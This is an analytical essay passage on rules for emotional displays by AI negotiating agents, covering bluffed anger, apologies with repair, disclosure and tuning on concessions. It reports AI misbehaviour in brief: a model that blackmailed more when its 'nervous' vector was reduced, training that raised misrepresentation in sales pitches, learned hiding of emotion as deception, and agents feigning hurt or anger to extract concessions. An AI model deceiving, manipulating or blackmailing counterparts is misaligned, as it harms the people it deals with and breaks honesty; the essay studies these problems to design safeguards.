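One objection is that few negotiations are pure conflict. The dealer and the buyer disagree about the price, but both gain if the dealer learns that the buyer needs the forklift by Friday. However, an agent can state the deadline without emotion, and more precisely than by sounding pleased. A more serious objection is that a neutral agent may close fewer deals. When Long and colleagues removed the emotion labels from EmoDistill's training and prompts, the share of debt negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 90% to 50%, though the completed deals were worth nearly as much as before. But a simpler version, which only imitated good replies, still reached a deal 90% of the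 time without the labels, so the drop may have come from the training method. Removing the labels also did not stop the model from writing emotionally.

Anthropic worries that training a model not to express its internal emotion concepts may teach it to hide them while they remain active. Anthropic calls this "a form of learned deception" and thinks it could spread to other behaviour.

This is a good reason not to train a model to keep a neutral tone. It is a much weaker reason not to ask for a neutral tone in a prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The argument would apply if the deployer retrained its agent on transcripts stripped of emotion, or if enough deployers wanted unemotional agents that developers began training models to be unemotional. Even then the danger is conjecture, because Anthropic steered its model and did not test the effects of training one to suppress emotion.

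A neutral tone can also hide a useful warning from the deployer, since an outburst may reveal a state that leads to cheating. The deployer could have the agent report problems in a private log, or monitor the emotion vectors for spikes, as Anthropic suggests. The dealer does not need to see either. Training away the agent's unease would be riskier, because the model Anthropic tested blackmailed more often when the activity of its "nervous" vector was reduced.

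### Anger only when the agent will act on it

If an agent shows anger only when it is about to leave, the other side can treat that anger as a reliable warning. A deployer could enforce this rule with software outside the model that ends the negotiation whenever the other side refuses an angry "final offer".

An auditor could check a less strict version of the rule by counting. In a hypothetical example, two purchasing agents each negotiate 200 times with a scripted seller that refuses to lower its price, and each shows anger in 100 of those negotiations.

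| | Walks away | Stays | Chance of a walkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, angry | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| First agent, not angry | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Second agent, angry | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Second agent, not angry | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The first agent's anger helps a seller predict a walkout. The agent was angry in 60 of the 75 negotiations it left (80%) and in 40 of the 125 in which it stayed (32%), a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A seller who sees the anger should raise the estimated chance of a walkout from 37.5% to 60%. The second agent was angry in half of the negotiations it left and half of those in which it stayed, so its anger does not help the seller predict whether it will leave.

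Sampling error matters more for the second agent. The first agent's gap of 45 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 33 to 57. The second agent's measured gap is zero, but the true gap could be up to 13 points in either direction, so the auditor would need more negotiations to rule out a small one.

The script should never let sellers give in. If they could, the agent would often stay because its anger had worked, and the auditor would wrongly count those cases as bluffs. The auditor should also vary the seller's price. An agent might get angry at every quote above €11,000 and no others, and walk away mostly from those quotes. Its anger would then predict walkouts, but the dealer would learn nothing new from it, because the dealer set the price.

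Even the first agent breaks the strict rule, since it stayed in 40 negotiations after showing anger. The dealer in the earlier example should give in to anger only if the chance of a walkout is above 60%. This agent's chance is exactly 60%, so the dealer does equally well by giving in or holding firm. If the agent always left after showing anger, the dealer should always give in.

That gives deployers a reason to bind their agents to low limits so that their threats are true, as they might also do to get a complaint verified. The rule prevents bluffing, but agents can still use true threats to bully the other side.

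An agent can also pass the audit by bargaining badly. If a group had equal numbers of the angry and neutral buyers that Luca and colleagues tested, anger would predict rejection with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, slightly better than the first invented agent's. But the angry buyers refused almost every deal they could afford. A deployer should therefore count the good deals its agent abandons as well as the threats it carries out.

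### Regret that comes with a repair

If a selling agent delivers a forklift late and writes that it deeply regrets the delay, this rule would also require it to offer something, such as a credit on the invoice. In the models of costly apology, the payment deters repeated lapses only if it takes away what the offender gained.

The right size for the credit depends on how often the seller pays it. If late delivery saves the seller €400 and only half of buyers complain, a €400 credit for those who complain costs an average of €200 per late delivery, so the seller still gains €200. The credit would have to exceed €800 to make late delivery a loss for the seller. If the seller instead credits every late delivery, anything above €400 is enough.

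The rule should apply only to regret for harm that the agent or its deployer caused, and the agent should always be allowed to report a problem in plain words. Otherwise, a deployer might respond by telling its agent never to apologise, and customers would lose some useful messages, such as "sorry, that part won't arrive until Monday", which gives them time to make other plans.

The Uber experiment suggests that companies would lose little by giving up apologies without compensation, because those apologies had no clear effect on what riders spent. In the laboratory study of broken promises, however, people were more likely to trust someone again after an apology alone. If an AI agent's apologies have the same effect, customers might give a careless seller a second chance just because its agent apologized. Requiring a repair along with the apology would do the most good in such cases.

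In a price negotiation, the repair would be a concession. An agent that wrote "I'm sorry, I can't go any lower" would have to offer something else, perhaps free delivery. The agent can follow this rule only if the deployer gives it the authority and budget to do so.

### Saying what the displays are for

This rule goes further than the European duty to disclose that the agent is an AI, because it also covers the purpose of the emotion. The furniture retailer might have to write, "Our assistant says it is hurt after every first offer because customers then tend to pay more." A customer who read this would know that the agent's hurt had nothing to do with the offer. A vaguer notice, such as "Our assistant may express emotion to improve your experience", would not help.

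Labels change how people judge emotional messages, as the experiments on AI-written empathy found. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people judged messages labeled "AI-assisted" as less warm and less revealing of the sender's moral character. Such a label also lowers the value of sincere messages. Disclosing when and how often an agent shows an emotion would let readers discount only the displays that deserve it.

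A customer who finds an agent's hurt unconvincing may still raise an offer. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, imagine an AI that is not sentient but has an expressive face and voice, and a label reading "I am not sentient." A user may believe the label and still feel that the machine is sentient. If that feeling makes people pay more, the retailer's notice would correct the customer's belief but leave most of the effect on the price. An experiment could test this by having people bargain with and without the notice and comparing what they pay.

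### Whether a display fits the agent

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers adjust an AI system's appearance, as well as its label, so that it elicits emotional reactions appropriate to its capacities and moral status, meaning how much it matters for its own sake. A simple tool whose cute face inspires deep empathy breaks this rule. So would a sentient AI that longed to live but could communicate only through a plain box asking whether to delete the program. A system can also prompt the wrong kind of reaction, for instance by screaming in apparent agony when it is happy.

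These rules make an exception for fiction and role-play. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, Claude agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees, and one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In character, the agent wiped away a tear while haggling over an old folding bike, but nobody reading that would think they had hurt a real person.

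Emotional alignment can conflict with the rule about acting on displays. Suppose the forklift agent has no feelings but will certainly walk away. Its display of anger predicts its next move, but also invites the dealer to feel guilty towards something that cannot be hurt. If the agent instead really does feel hurt by every offer, saying so might fit its nature, but the dealer would learn nothing about its price limit. The agent can avoid both problems by saying "I will end this negotiation unless you reduce the price", if that is true.

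Emotional alignment is also harder to check than walkouts, which an auditor can count, because experts disagree about whether any AI could be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designs should reflect this uncertainty, with fewer faces and voices on systems that are less likely to matter morally. They would probably let companies sell clearly labeled but emotionally misleading products to adults, but perhaps not to children. This allowance fits companion apps better than bargaining, because the forklift dealer did not choose the buyer's agent.

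Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose a way to score a chatbot's empathy by comparing it with what the user seems to need. They use three features of the wording as proxies for signal cost:

- **Emotional richness:** "I'm really sorry, that must feel overwhelming" scores higher than "Ok, I understand".
- **Perspective-taking:** the reply shows why the user might feel that way.
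- **Contextual tailoring:** "your mom's surgery" scores higher than "that situation".

They score the user's message for demand and the chatbot's reply for supply, then calculate

appropriateness = 10 − |demand − α × supply|

where α is below 1 because people rate chatbots as less empathic than humans who use similar words. Suppose α is 0.8. If a user's message has a demand of 8, a reply with a supply of 8 scores 8.4 and a reply with a supply of 10 scores a perfect 10. The formula therefore rewards a chatbot for laying on extra empathy to overcome people's doubts about it, when those doubts may be justified.

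The bigger problem is that these proxies do not measure effort. A person who mentions the surgery has had to listen, but a language model can write "your mom's surgery" as easily as "that situation", so a high score would not show that the sympathy was honest. The score could still help a deployer find excessive displays. If a customer asks a routine question about a sofa (demand 1) and the agent replies with a lot of sympathy (supply 9), the exchange scores only 3.8. Juan and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real conversations.

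### No tuning on concessions

EmoDistill, an example of tuning on concessions, learned which emotion to show from a single score for each complete negotiation. For each turn, the score added the other side's movement towards the agent's target and subtracted the agent's own retreat, both as shares of the initial gap. Later turns counted for less, so a turn in which a debtor closed 20% of the gap and the agent gave up 5% contributed at most 0.15. A deal added 2 points and a breakdown subtracted 2. The score did not take into account whether an emotion informed or misled the debtor.

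In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested similar tuning on sales pitches. They had two small language models write competing pitches for real electronics products, while GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities. They then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

With this second method, a Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, and real people preferred its pitches at almost the same rate (520 of 925). The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. A Qwen model trained by the first method became barely more persuasive, but the share of its pitches with misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Both models had instructions to stay truthful. These increases are small in absolute terms and concern factual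 claims rather than emotions. Still, they show that training on customers' choices can make a seller less honest without anyone intending it.

The line is hard to draw because an agent's profit in a price negotiation comes largely from the other side's concessions, so any training on profit is partly training on concessions. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that learned only from the economic results of its deals and progressed in four phases from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. A company that tries ten prompts and keeps the most profitable one is also optimizing its agent for profit, though more crudely.

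A narrower rule would be more practical. The deployer could tune one component to make profitable offers and a separate one to write the messages, with the second tuned only on whether readers understand them. If a single model does both, the deployer could repeat the audit after training and discard any version whose emotional displays had become less informative.

Long and colleagues argue that polite, accommodating models are easy targets for emotional pressure, so agents need training to protect their users. That justifies training an agent to keep its price when the other party gets angry, but not training it to display anger itself.

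### If competitors do not follow the rules

Suppose two furniture shops sell through AI agents. If neither agent feigns hurt, each shop earns €50,000 a month. If only one agent does, its shop earns €60,000 and the rival shop €35,000. If both do, customers become wary and each shop earns €45,000. Each shop earns more if its agent feigns hurt, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither agent did. This is a social dilemma like the one the agents play in the laboratory, and a ban on feigned hurt that binds both shops would solve it.

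Warmth may be different, because in the MIT competition warm agents closed more deals, and their opponents gained even more from the warmth than the agents did. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the competition, found that people's ratings of their negotiations with the agents correlated with the ratings that AI opponents gave (r = 0.54), so warmth may please people too. A deployer that gave up warmth alone would probably lose deals, and both sides of a negotiation might be worse off if every deployer gave it up.

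That would change if warmth won business mainly by making competitors look cold. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* warns of a race in which everyone has to express more and more warmth to have the same effect. A shared limit on warmth would then do little harm. The competition can't show whether this happens, because every agent faced every other and no buyer chose between a warm seller and a cold one. For now, the case for shared rules against feigned hurt and anger is stronger than the case for rules against friendliness.

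Deployers may lose nothing by giving up aggression. In the office market, Anthropic found that sellers with aggressive instructions were no more likely to sell their items. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. However, the participants were colleagues trading cheap belongings, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

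The same experiment suggests that complaints would be a poor way to enforce any rule, because people who don't notice a worse price are unlikely to report the display that caused it. Agents running on the stronger of two Claude models sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. Yet participants rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 was perfectly fair).

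An online marketplace is better placed to notice problems because it can see both sides' messages and the results of thousands of sales. It can also audit agents before admitting them and suspend the company behind an agent that fails. But many marketplaces earn a commission on each completed sale. They lose money when an agent walks away and make money when false warmth closes a deal, so they have more reason to police anger than false warmth. Buyers and sellers would therefore need some say in the rules.

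A deployer can adopt some rules without waiting for a marketplace to act. It can pay for its agent's mistakes and stop the agent from making threats it won't carry out. Both should make the agent more believable to partners who deal with the company again. Disclosure is harder to adopt alone, because the first seller to admit that its agent displays hurt as a sales technique may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet.

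### Human and AI counterparts

Stricter rules may be justified when the other party is a person. An angry message can frighten a customer, and a plea can make them feel guilty, even if the price does not change. Long and colleagues consider EmoDistill suitable only for negotiations between AI agents, with clear objectives and records of what happens.

Anthropic sets different rules in Claude's constitution. The ban on exploiting emotions protects users, the people Claude is working with. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the person on the other side, but it does not have to represent their interests. It should be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return and may treat hostile ones with suspicion, but its core values should stay the same with both.

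The honesty rules, which cover acting on threats, paying for mistakes and tuning, should probably apply whether the counterpart is a person or an AI. An AI counterpart usually spends someone else's money, and that person loses as much from a false display as if they had read it themselves. A neutral tone matters less between AI agents, provided that their displays are accurate.

Agents could disclose more to each other than to people. A purchasing agent could send the seller's agent its audit results, such as how often it walks away after showing anger. Software can apply Bayes' rule to those figures, which few customers would do while shopping.

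The two cases are hard to separate in practice because a manager may read the whole exchange between two agents before approving a deal. An agent should therefore follow the stricter rules unless it knows that only software will read its messages. Even then, feigned anger can harm people. If it leads a debtor's agent to accept a harsher repayment plan, the debtor still has to make the payments.
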